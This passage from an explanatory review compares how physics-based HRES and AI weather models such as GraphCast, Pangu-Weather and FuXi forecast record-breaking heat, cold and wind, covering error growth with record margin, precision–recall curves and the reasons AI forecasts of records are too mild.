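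Zhang and colleagues varied the test in several other ways. HRES did better on records in every variation, at all or almost all lead times.

| What they changed | Alternative explanation that the check addresses |
|---|---|
| Test year 2018 instead of 2020 | The result comes from one year's weather |
| Each season separately | Events in one season dominate the average |
| Each climate zone separately | One part of the world dominates the average |
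| Target times of 06 and 18 UTC | The result depends on the time of day |
| Only the largest exceedance per cell and month | Long events count too many times |
| A 31-day window instead of calendar months | Ordinary seasonal change creates the records |
| Operational variants with HRES-fc0 | Different starting states and references create the gap |

In 2018 the tropical Pacific moved from La Niña, the cool phase of a natural cycle in sea temperatures, towards El Niño, the warm phase. That makes the year a useful contrast to 2020, when the Pacific moved from El Niño to La Niña, because the cycle strongly influences where temperature records occur, especially in the tropics. The 2018 check did not include FuXi, so the original study's evidence on FuXi comes from a single year.

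Zhang and colleagues divided the year into four three-month blocks and found the same ranking in each. Heat records in January and July usually have different causes. A warm winter spell often comes from mild air arriving from elsewhere, whereas dry soil can make a summer heatwave hotter. If the AI models had failed on only one of these processes, their disadvantage should have disappeared in some seasons.

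In their preprint, they divided the world into three zones at 20° north and 20° south, and repeated this split for the operational variants and for 2018. The southern zone gives weaker evidence than the other two, since South America and Australia had few or no records in the main test. It also extended to the South Pole, so it included the Antarctic cells that the main test left out.

The test at 06 and 18 UTC fills some of those gaps on the map, but it also gives the AI models an unusually large advantage at the shortest lead time. In a six-hour forecast from 00 UTC, ERA5's nine-hour look-ahead can give an AI model information from three hours after the forecast time. Zhang and colleagues also ran this test with the operational variants, which lack that advantage, and the ranking was the same.

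These seven checks provide less evidence than seven independent ones would, because most use the same year, the same forecasts and many of the same heatwaves. All seven also select cases in which a record occurred, which favours models that predict extremes often. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test, discussed later with false alarms, that selected cases based on the forecasts instead.

### Why the confidence bands are too narrow

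Around each curve, Zhang and colleagues drew a band that is meant to contain the true error with 95% confidence. If *n* is the number of records and *σ* is the standard deviation of the squared errors, the band extends on each side by approximately

$$1.96\times\frac{\sigma}{2\,\mathrm{RMSE}\,\sqrt{n}}$$

The band narrows as *n* grows, because errors in independent cases partly cancel. With 162,751 heat records, the band would be only ±0.01 K if a model had an RMSE of 3 K and its errors followed a bell curve around zero.

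But errors within one heatwave are correlated and don't cancel in this way. When pairs of squared errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their mean is larger by a factor of

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

Even a tiny *ρ* has a large effect when *n* is this big. With *ρ* = 0.001, the factor is about 164, so the 162,751 records carry only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the band in the example widens from ±0.01 K to ±0.13 K. It would not take much dependence to produce that value. For example, *ρ* would be about 0.001 if the records came from about 160 heatwaves of 1,000 records each, with a correlation of 0.16 within each heatwave and none between heatwaves.

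There are two reasons not to widen the bands too far. First, Biegert and colleagues point out that forecast errors are less dependent than the weather, because a good forecast accounts for much of the weather's pattern. Second, all the models are tested on the same records. A heatwave that is hard for every model to forecast raises all the curves together, so the difference between two models can be more certain than either curve alone. A paired test would take advantage of this by using the difference between models in each case.

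At short lead times, the gaps between HRES and the AI models are probably too large to be explained by uncertainty, even if the uncertainty bands were wider. On the coarser grid, the gap on heat records at two days is more than 0.5 K. The width of the bands matters more after day five, when the curves are closer and a small advantage for HRES could reflect a few large events.

### The most extreme 5% of weather

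An earlier study, *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024), found results more favourable to AI, although it too scored only cases in which an extreme had occurred. It compared forecasts for 2020 from HRES and the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, measuring RMSE on the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of values at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days.

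Globally, GraphCast had significantly smaller errors than HRES for all three kinds of extreme at most lead times, with the largest advantage for heat and wind. Pangu-Weather performed roughly as well as HRES. It was significantly better only for heat one to three days ahead, and it was worse for heat and wind at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues call the AI models' overall advantage in this study marginal.

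The global averages combine regions with very different results. GraphCast did better than HRES for every kind of extreme in the tropics and the North Pacific. HRES did significantly better than both AI models for heat in North America, East Asia and Antarctica, and for cold in Antarctica and in Australia and New Zealand. Olivetti and Messori suggest that missing inputs may partly explain these differences. For example, neither AI model receives soil moisture, which affects how hot a dry region becomes.

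Their paired statistical test allowed for extremes occurring close together in space and time, so it suits clustered weather better than the bands in the 2026 study. They divided the sum of squared errors by the number of all cases, including the 95% that were not extreme, which makes every RMSE smaller by a factor of about 4.5 but leaves the ranking unchanged. The sizes of their errors are therefore not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

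The two studies could mean that AI models cope well with moderately extreme weather and fall behind only when a value exceeds everything in the local record, although the studies differed in more than the rarity of their events. A value in the top 5% is about 55 times as common as a heat record in the 2026 study and about 270 times as common as a cold record. Most values in the top 5% lie well within the range of the training data.

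| | Olivetti and Messori | Zhang and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | one for the globe or for a whole region | one for each cell and month |
| Area | land and sea, including Antarctica | land outside the Antarctic region |
| Grid | 1.5° | 0.25° |
| AI models start from | ECMWF's real-time state | ERA5 |
| Reference for HRES | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |

The thresholds select quite different weather. With a single global threshold, the hottest 5% come mainly from places that are always hot, and many of the coldest 5% come from the polar regions. A January afternoon of 22.4 °C in central California would be a record in the 2026 study but would not be among the world's hottest 5%, whereas an ordinary summer afternoon in the Sahara would be. GraphCast's lead on global heat extremes therefore largely reflects its forecasts for hot places and is weaker evidence of how well it predicts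 unusual heat.

The choice of reference complicates the comparison just as much. Olivetti and Messori scored every model against ERA5, and by that measure HRES also does worse than the AI models on temperature records, as the two-day figures above show. The reference may explain some of the disagreement about heat and cold, but probably not all of it, because GraphCast's operational variant had also trained on HRES-fc0 and so shared part of HRES's disadvantage.

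The choice of reference data may also explain why the two studies disagree about lead time. Olivetti and Messori found that the AI models did worse relative to HRES as lead time increased, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they caught up on records. If HRES begins with an error because ERA5 differs from its starting state, that error matters most on day 1 and less as ordinary forecast errors grow. Olivetti and Messori instead suggest that AI forecasts become increasingly blurred and that small errors build up from step to step. Blurring could well harm forecasts of extremes, but they saw the same trend in RMSE over all weather, which blurring usually lowers.

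The comparison is cleaner for wind because Van Velthoven and colleagues measured errors on all winds and on record winds against the same reference (ERA5), on the same 1.5° grid and over the same land cells. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on all winds (0.57–0.63 m/s compared with 0.65 m/s) but larger errors on record winds (1.50–1.60 m/s compared with 1.35 m/s). The reversal must therefore come from restricting the test to observed records, which picks out unprecedented winds and also leaves out every false alarm.

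## How the error grows with the margin of the record

An average over all records gives a value 0.1 K above the old record the same weight as one 6 K above it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared errors at different margins and found that the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin, while those of HRES grew much less or hardly at all. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and these biases grew with the margin.

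### Sorting the records by margin

Zhang and colleagues computed the RMSE and bias of forecasts made two days ahead, first for all records and then only for those that broke the old record by at least a set margin. They raised that margin in stages to about 6 K for temperature and 6 m/s for wind.

The average margin of the records behind each point is therefore larger than the minimum. For example, if five heat records had margins of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 2.8 and 6.4 K, the point for "at least 2 K" would use the last two, whose average margin is 4.6 K. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, since any record with a margin of at least 4 K counts towards the point for 3 K. This makes the curves smoother than if each record counted only once, so their nearly straight shape is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it looks.

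Few records reach the largest margins. If the margins followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1 K, only 0.25% (e⁻⁶) would reach 6 K, or about 400 of the 162,751 heat records and 80 of the 32,991 cold records. One large heatwave can set 400 records in an afternoon, so the points at the largest margins on the curves may come from only one or two events.

### Errors at a lead time of two days

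These results are also available only as curves, so the ranges below, which cover all four models and all margins, are rough readings from the axes.

| | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records | about 2 to 5 K | about 0 to −5 K |
| Cold records | about 2 to 10 K | about 0 to +10 K |
| Wind records | about 2 to 14 m/s | about +2 to −12 m/s |

The large values are the AI models' errors at large margins. The axes also cover the confidence bands, so the errors themselves may be somewhat smaller than the extremes in the table.

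For cold records, the RMSE of HRES stays at roughly 2 K as the margin grows. The worst AI forecasts of the most extreme cold have errors about five times as large. HRES underestimates heat and wind records as the margin grows, but far less than the AI models do.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues described HRES's error as nearly constant for both heat and cold records, and mentioned a mild underestimation only for wind. In the published paper, they describe the error as nearly constant only for cold, and mention a mild underestimation for both heat and wind. The new wording slightly weakens the contrast with the AI models for heat, although the axes have the same ranges in both versions.

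Across all weather in 2020, every model had a fairly small bias, so the AI models' bias on records doesn't come from a general tendency to forecast too low or too high. GraphCast's forecasts were slightly too cool on average, while FuXi's were too warm at lead times of more than seven days. All the models, including HRES, slightly underestimated wind speed.

Zhang and colleagues mapped the bias in GraphCast's two-day forecasts of record heat and found that the forecasts were too cool in the tropics, the subtropics and higher latitudes, even though different processes cause record heat in these regions. On the corresponding map for HRES, the errors were more evenly split between too hot and too cool.

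### Splitting the error into bias and spread

Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias is the main source of the AI models' error on records. The squared RMSE, as before, is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2=\mathrm{bias}^2+\mathrm{spread}^2$$

where the spread is the standard deviation of the errors. In the following invented example, the spread is 1.5 K throughout and only the bias changes.

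| Heat forecasts | Bias | Spread | RMSE | Bias² as a share of RMSE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, all records | −1.0 K | 1.5 K | 1.8 K | 31% |
| AI model, margins of at least 6 K | −4.5 K | 1.5 K | 4.7 K | 90% |
| Physics-based model, all records | −0.2 K | 1.5 K | 1.5 K | 2% |
| Physics-based model, margins of at least 6 K | −1.0 K | 1.5 K | 1.8 K | 31% |

Once the bias is much larger than the spread, the RMSE is almost equal to the size of the bias. If the bias then grows linearly, so does the RMSE.

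The real curves fit this pattern. The largest RMSE and the largest bias are both about 5 K for heat and about 10 K for cold, so the errors can have little spread around the bias. For wind, the largest RMSE is about 14 m/s and the largest bias is about 12 m/s. If both values come from the same model at the same margin, bias accounts for 144/196, or 73%, of the squared error, and the spread is about 7 m/s. Wind forecasts at large margins are therefore far too weak on average, and their errors vary widely from case to case.

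This calculation probably understates the role of bias. Each group mixes records with different margins, so if the bias depends on the margin, differences in bias within a group are counted as spread.

A forecaster couldn't remove this bias by adding a fixed correction. In the example, a typical record would need a correction of 1 K and an extreme one 4.5 K, but nobody knows the margin until the weather has happened. Adding 4.5 K to every hot forecast would make forecasts for ordinary hot days less accurate.

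### Other lead times and reference data

The AI models' errors also grow with the margin at lead times of 12 hours and 5 days. A June 2025 conference poster by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Numerical Models Still Outperform AI models in Forecasting Record-breaking Events*, shows an early version of the curves. Judging by its axes, the largest errors 12 hours ahead are about 2.5 K for heat, 7 K for cold and 10 m/s for wind. The 7 K error is surprisingly large for a 12-hour forecast, since much of the cold air is usually in place when the forecast starts.

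The poster also shows curves for forecasts two days ahead, with maximum errors of about 4 K for heat and 18 m/s for wind. In the preprint two months later, these were about 5 K and 14 m/s. The most extreme points are evidently sensitive to details of the analysis, as expected if they depend on few events.

The HRES curve can't stay nearly flat at every lead time. When the lead time is too long for forecasts to contain useful information about a heatwave, each extra kelvin of margin adds a kelvin to any model's average error.

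HRES is scored against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5, which may make the HRES curve flatter than it should be. HRES-fc0 tends to be milder than ERA5 where ERA5 has a record. This probably helps HRES most at the largest margins, where the AI models are scored against ERA5's most extreme values.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their second comparison, which used the operational variants and took HRES-fc0 as the only reference. This removes the mismatch for HRES but creates another problem, because the thresholds still come from ERA5. Suppose HRES-fc0 is always 4 K colder than ERA5 in some mountain cell. A night that only comes close to the old record in ERA5 can then count as a cold record with a margin of almost 4 K. HRES will reproduce the difference between the data sets, but the operational Pangu-Weather was trained only on ERA5 and will tend to forecast ERA5's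 warmer values. Its error will then grow with the margin even though the night set no record in ERA5.

The poster contains a hint of this effect. The operational variants' largest 12-hour error for heat is about 5 K, twice that in the main comparison. The problem is smaller for GraphCast's operational variant, which was also trained on HRES-fc0. The pattern also appeared in the 2018 forecasts from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but agree, so the choice of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference between HRES and the AI models.

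### Whether the AI forecasts have a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had an implicit "soft" cap at around the most extreme value in the training data for each place. In a University of Geneva press release, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says more strongly that the models tend to be limited to extremes already observed, "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

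A strict ceiling makes a prediction that the curves can test. Let *r* be the old record, *o* the new value and *d* = *o* − *r* the margin. If a heat forecast *f* can never exceed *r*, then

$$f-o\;\le\;r-o\;=\;-d$$

so the forecast is too low by at least the full margin. If the old record is 39 °C and the temperature reaches 45 °C, the best possible forecast under this ceiling is 39 °C, with an error of −6 K. Each extra kelvin of margin makes the best possible error one kelvin worse.

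The curves start from a minimum margin, which changes the expected values but not the basic idea. If the records above any minimum exceed it by 1 K on average, then the bias under a strict ceiling would be at best:

| Minimum margin | Strict ceiling at the old record | Forecasts that cover half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | −1 K | −0.5 K |
| 3 K | −4 K | −2 K |
| 6 K | −7 K | −3.5 K |

The heat curves show that the AI models' forecasts were not strictly capped at the old record. If they had been, the bias would be −6 K or worse for records broken by at least 6 K, but the heat axis ends before −6 K. Even the most biased AI model therefore forecast temperatures above the old record on average in these cases. The steepest curve drops by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 K for each kelvin of minimum margin. This is consistent with a soft cap, where forecasts exceed the old record by only a small part of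 the true margin.

The cold and wind curves are steeper than a ceiling alone would explain. The largest bias rises by very roughly 1.2 to 1.7 K per kelvin for cold and by 1.7 to 2 m/s per m/s for wind, possibly because a few records have very large margins. Raising the minimum margin by 1 K can then raise the average margin by more than 1 K, and under a strict ceiling the bias would grow as fast as the average margin.

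The models may also miss some of these events altogether. Suppose the old wind record in a grid cell is 15 m/s, the wind reaches 21 m/s and the model puts the storm in the wrong place. It might forecast 9 m/s for that cell, an error of −12 m/s, which is twice the margin. A ceiling on the model's forecasts would not explain this error, because 9 m/s is well below values that are common in its training data.

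A better test for a cap would include hot days that fell just short of the record. If the cap lies near the old record, the bias should be small below it and start to grow there. If the bias grows just as quickly among ordinary hot days, its growth doesn't depend on the old record. The published curves cover only record-breaking events, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) examined land temperatures in the northern winter and found that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, an AI model from a team led by Nvidia, were too cold on average. The bias was strongest when they forecast the hottest temperatures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias on records to a failure to extrapolate, whereas Wessel and colleagues argue that many reported weaknesses of AI models come from comparing single-valued forecasts that estimate different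 quantities.

### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada brought temperatures of up to 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous all-time record. More than 1,400 people died. According to Tandon, the heatwave broke local records by up to 5 °C, which would put it near the right-hand end of the curves for heat.

Pasche and colleagues examined the heatwave in *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, using forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. They compared the RMSE over a region around the worst heat for 27–29 June with the RMSE over the same region in early summer 2022, when there was no extreme heatwave.

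HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at lead times of up to 6.5 days, which was not the case in 2022. At lead times of more than a week, every model did much worse than in 2022. At worst, the AI models' errors were at least three times as large as in 2022, and HRES's were about twice as large. The team started the AI forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC to avoid ERA5's extra look-ahead. For lead times beyond 3.75 days, it compared them with HRES forecasts that had started six hours earlier. This put HRES at a slight disadvantage, which makes its smaller errors up to 6.5 days more convincing.

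The results for single cities were less clear. In the grid cells nearest to Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, every model's error reached at least twice the usual error of a ten-day HRES forecast, and four times in Portland. FourCastNet did worst, but no model was best throughout. GraphCast and HRES often had the smallest errors at short lead times. When temperatures fell again in early July, HRES made larger errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, especially in Seattle and Portland. A test that included those days could therefore have favoured the AI models.

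FourCastNet underestimated the area of extreme heat during the heatwave, but some Pangu-Weather forecasts overestimated it.

McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) also examined the heatwave in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a collection of case studies for testing weather models. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model. Only AIFS forecast the peak temperature better than HRES at all lead times. No AI model beat HRES on the overnight low, which matters for health because people need cooler nights to recover from the heat of the day.

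AIFS's success suggests that at least some AI models can forecast records broken by a very large margin. However, McGovern and colleagues note that some recent AI models train on the complete ERA5 archive. If a model's training data include June 2021, the heatwave does not test how it handles unprecedented weather.

Their benchmark also includes "marginal" events, which are less extreme and help reveal models that forecast extremes too often. All the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES on these events. For major freezes, the AI models had difficulty forecasting the lowest temperatures at longer lead times. McGovern and colleagues suggest that the models may have a warm bias, like the one Zhang and colleagues found for cold records, or that such cold may simply be hard to predict.

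Pasche and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the North American winter storm of February 2021. In College Station, Texas, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES for wind chill, which combines temperature and wind speed into a measure of how cold the air feels, although every model forecast the coldest period poorly. The same two AI models also had smaller errors for temperature alone. HRES did better on average across the thousands of cold records in 2020, so this storm alone would give a misleading picture of how the models compare on extreme cold.

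A case study covers many grid cells and hours, but all from one weather event. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the case studies' results were inconsistent because they often depended on the type of extreme and the specific event.

Comparing the models on famous disasters may also put HRES at a disadvantage. Pasche and colleagues point out that some events may have caused so much damage partly because the official forecasts were poor. Many of those forecasts come from physics-based models such as HRES, so a list of the most damaging events could over-represent HRES's failures.

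## How often the models forecast a record

In 2020 the three AI models forecast fewer heat, cold and wind records than ERA5 contains, while HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contains. Zhang and colleagues also found that HRES was better than the AI models at predicting where and when records would occur, in a test that counts both false alarms and misses.

The size of a forecast's error doesn't determine whether it predicted a record. Suppose the old record is 39.0 °C. If the temperature reaches 39.3 °C, a forecast of 38.9 °C is only 0.4 K off but misses the record. If it reaches 45 °C, a forecast of 40 °C is 5 K off but correctly predicts a record. A warning service that acts on any forecast above the old record would act only in the second case.

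### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a record that the model forecast, a miss is one that it didn't, and a false alarm is a forecast record that did not occur. Two ratios summarise the counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Precision is the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. Here are two invented models, tested on 100,000 cases with 100 records among them:

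| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% | 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% | 40% |

Model B's warnings are more often correct, but it misses more records. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Overall accuracy wouldn't help in choosing between them, because both models are right in more than 99.9% of cases, and a model that never forecast a record would be right in exactly 99.9%.

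If a model forecasts a record one grid cell away from where it occurs, or 12 hours too early, the forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues gave every cell the same weight in these counts, unlike in their RMSE, so a small cell in northern Siberia counts as much as a large one at the equator.

### The number of records forecast

The AI models forecast too few heat, cold and wind records, so they have few hits, many misses and low recall. HRES's totals are close to those of HRES-fc0, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The excess is probably no more than about a fifth, since the heat axis in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues ends at 200,000 and HRES-fc0 has 170,136 heat records. The gap between HRES and the AI models was wider in 2022. Biegert and colleagues report that HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred that year,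 and the AI models at most 0.6 times as many.

A small bias is enough to make a model miss many records, because most records beat the old one by only a little. If the margins followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1 K, 63% would be smaller than 1 K. A model that forecast every record exactly 1 K too cool would miss all of those, even though that is a small error for a forecast several days ahead.

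The number of records Pangu-Weather forecasts alternately rises and falls as lead time increases. This is because its forecasts for half-day lead times, such as 36 hours, end with the 6-hour network, which forecasts a different number of records than the 24-hour network. Both networks were trained on the same years of ERA5, so the range of the training data can't be the only thing that determines how often a model forecasts a record. Wessel and colleagues found that newer AI ensembles missed fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, so not all AI models miss more records than physics-based ones.

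HRES's close match with HRES-fc0 is weaker evidence of skill for cold and wind than it seems. Judging by the legends of the preprint's maps, no land cell in ERA5 had more than about 10 wind records or 35 cold records in 2020. In HRES-fc0, some cells had around 700 of each, out of 732 tested times. Real weather couldn't break records that often, so HRES-fc0 must be consistently windier or colder than ERA5 in those cells. HRES probably shares these differences, so it can get hundreds of hits there without forecasting anything unusual.

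### How a single forecast value gives a curve

A deterministic model has only one precision and one recall at each lead time. But a forecaster who especially wants to avoid misses could use the same forecasts more cautiously, for example by issuing a warning whenever the forecast comes within 1 K of the old record. Zhang and colleagues imitated such choices by shifting all the forecasts up or down:

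$$\text{scaled forecast}=\text{forecast}+\text{gain}\times\sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's forecasts for that cell, month and lead time, estimated from the 2020 forecasts. The researchers varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and counted the hits, misses and false alarms at each value. Raising the gain produces more forecast records for heat and wind but fewer for cold.

Suppose a hypothetical cell has an old heat record of 30.0 °C and a *σ* of 4 K. The table shows how six forecasts (in °C) for that cell change as the gain rises.

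| Case | Record occurred? | Gain −0.5 | Gain 0 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 30.2 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| 2 | no | 28.6 | 30.6 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| 3 | yes | 27.2 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | no | 26.6 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 32.6 |
| 5 | yes | 25.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| 6 | no | 23.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Number above 30.0 °C | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Precision | | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 3/5 |
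| Recall | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The original forecasts (gain 0) correctly predict one of the three records and give one false alarm. Adding 4 K correctly predicts all three but adds a second false alarm. Each column gives one point on the model's precision–recall curve. One model's curve lies above another's if the first model has higher precision at the same recall.

Raising the forecast has the same effect as lowering the threshold, since

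$$f+g\sigma>r\quad\text{exactly when}\quad f>r-g\sigma$$

where *f* is the forecast, *g* the gain and *r* the old record. Suppose one model is a copy of another except that its forecasts are too cool by half a *σ* everywhere. It would forecast fewer records, but its curve would be the same apart from the ends, because a gain of 0.5 undoes the difference. The curves therefore largely set aside a uniform tendency to forecast too few records. They test whether a model's forecasts come closest to the old record, or furthest above it, in the places and at the times where records occur.

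Zhang and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, for suitable probability distributions, a fixed gain gives the same quantile at every location. With a bell curve, for example, a gain of 0.5 gives the value that the outcome has a 69% chance of staying below. This holds if *σ* measures the forecast's uncertainty, but the study's *σ* measures how much the forecasts vary within a month, which can be several kelvin even when a one-day forecast is accurate to 1 K. The justification is therefore only approximate, unless the ratio of the two quantities is the same everywhere.

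### What the curves add to the error comparison

HRES's curves lie above those of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for heat, cold and wind at all the lead times shown (12 hours, 2 days and 5 days).

This partly answers the objection that the RMSE on records favours models that forecast extremes often. A model that forecast them everywhere would have low precision. HRES forecasts more records than the AI models, but when the gain brings the models to the same recall, a smaller share of HRES's forecast records are false. Its advantage in this test therefore can't come simply from forecasting extremes more often.

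The two sides have different references, however, and precision depends on how common records are in the reference. Imagine a model that catches 60% of wind records and wrongly forecasts a record in 0.02% of all other cases. Over the 178,937,400 cell-times of 2020, its results would be:

| Reference | Wind records | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 53,345 | about 32,000 | about 35,800 | 47% |
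| HRES-fc0 | 338,235 | about 202,900 | about 35,700 | 85% |

The model is the same in both rows, and only the number of records to forecast differs. HRES therefore has an advantage in the main comparison for wind and, to a lesser degree, for cold. The totals for heat differ by only 5%, so the heat curves are the most informative of the three.

The method also applies each gain to the whole globe, although a model may need a large correction in one region and none in another. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* describes a test that corrects each model's forecasts statistically and turns them into probabilities. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings. HRES's higher curves are therefore good evidence that it does better when forecasts are used with little correction, but weaker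 evidence that it would still do better after a weather service applied local corrections.

### GraphCast's own test of extreme temperatures

Lam and colleagues had used a similar method in the GraphCast paper and reached a different result. They tested whether GraphCast and HRES could forecast temperatures in the hottest 2% for the place, month and time of day, on land outside the tropics in summer. GraphCast's precision–recall curves were above those of HRES 5 and 10 days ahead, while HRES did better 12 hours ahead. The results were generally similar for cold in winter and for thresholds of 5% and 0.5%.

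The two studies therefore agree about very short lead times but disagree at five days. An obvious possible reason is that the events differ in rarity. In the 2020 data, a temperature in the top 2% is about 22 times as common as a heat record. But the 0.5% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because Lam and colleagues took their thresholds from only six years, 2016–2021. Six Junes contain only 180 values for one place and time of day, so the top 0.5% begins close to the highest value in six years. Even so, that value can be well within the range of the 39 years of weather on which GraphCast trained.

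Their gain also worked differently, multiplying each forecast's distance from the median of past values by a factor from 0.8 to 4.5. If the median is 30 °C and the forecast is 36 °C, a gain of 1.5 raises the forecast to 39 °C. A forecast below the median stays below it, so no gain can turn it into a forecast of extreme heat. Zhang and colleagues consider their own version better justified. But both versions effectively lower the threshold and differ only in how far they lower it in each place, so this choice alone probably doesn't reverse the ranking.

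The source of the thresholds could matter more. Lam and colleagues set them separately for each reference, from ERA5 for GraphCast and from HRES-fc0 for HRES. Both models were therefore tested on about the same number of extremes, and HRES gained no hits merely because a cell is always colder in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. The results generally held when they used ERA5 thresholds for both models. At least for moderately extreme temperatures, the source of the thresholds doesn't seem to determine which model performs better.

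### Records that the AI models miss together

Zhang and colleagues also turned each forecast into a 1 if it exceeded the old record and a 0 if it didn't, did the same for the reference data, and calculated the correlations between these series. A correlation of 1 means that two series mark exactly the same records, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The preprint gives these values for forecasts two days ahead:

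| | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES and HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast and ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather and ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi and ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GraphCast and Pangu-Weather | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GraphCast and FuXi | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pangu-Weather and FuXi | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues present the correlation as a complement to precision and recall because it also uses the cases in which a model correctly forecast no record. With events this rare, those cases almost cancel out of the formula, which leaves

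$$\text{correlation}\approx\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

HRES forecast roughly as many heat records as occurred, so its precision and recall must both be near 60%. This means that about four in ten of the heat records it forecast did not occur in the forecast cell at the forecast time. GraphCast forecast too few heat and wind records, so its recall must be below 51% for heat and below 24% for wind, and its precision above those values.

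The preprint repeats the calculation for the operational variants, with HRES-fc0 as the reference for every model.

| Correlation with HRES-fc0 | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast, operational | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Pangu-Weather, operational | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

HRES still led, but its lead over GraphCast for cold shrank from 0.24 to 0.08. GraphCast's operational variant had also been trained on HRES-fc0, so it could learn which cells are always colder in that data set. Pangu-Weather's operational variant had not been trained on HRES-fc0, and its correlation for cold fell from 0.36 to 0.21. Much of the gap on cold records in the main comparison may therefore reflect differences between the data sets. For wind, the extra training barely helped GraphCast, and HRES's lead remained large.

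In the main comparison, the AI models agree with one another more closely than with ERA5, and they share many of their errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to err on the same events because the correlations between them are positive, but that alone isn't enough to show it, since two models that each correctly forecast some of the records will agree to some extent anyway. If the errors of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the two models would equal the product of their correlations with ERA5, which is 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.25 for heat and 0.24 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05 for wind. The actual correlations are higher, at 0.61 and 0.35. A second AI forecast therefore adds less independent evidence than its different design might suggest.

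Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models may have learned the same biases from their common training data. The models also start from the same ERA5 state, and some records are hard for any model to forecast, such as those that pass the old record by a tenth of a kelvin. The operational variants give some idea of how much these other causes matter, because they start from the same state as HRES. For heat, GraphCast's variant has a correlation of 0.47 with HRES, compared with 0.31 if their errors were unrelated. Its correlation with Pangu-Weather's variant is 0.49, compared with 0.20 if their errors were unrelated. GraphCast's variant therefore shares some errors with HRES, which is physics-based, but more with Pangu-Weather's variant.

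## Why the AI forecasts of records are too mild

Zhang and colleagues argue that the AI models' forecasts are too mild because neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data, whereas the physical equations in HRES still apply there. Wessel and colleagues point to averaging instead. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible, which is milder than most of the extremes that occur.

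A model that can't extrapolate needs more extreme training data or some built-in physics. But if the forecasts are too mild because the model averages possible outcomes, it may be working as its developers intended, and its forecasts will still tend to be too mild whenever a record occurs.

### Extrapolation

Training fits a network's output to the data, but it does not directly limit that output where there are no data. In their May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a figure from a 2025 paper by Shen and Meinshausen. The figure shows several networks trained on inputs between −2 and 2. All fit the training data almost perfectly, but their output outside that range is arbitrary.

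The physical equations in HRES apply equally to ordinary and unprecedented weather. For example, sinking dry air warms by about 10 K per kilometre because the rising pressure compresses it, whether it ends up at 30 °C or 50 °C. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi contain no such rule, and nothing forces them to conserve energy. HRES may also be less reliable in unprecedented weather, since its approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes rest partly on past observations.

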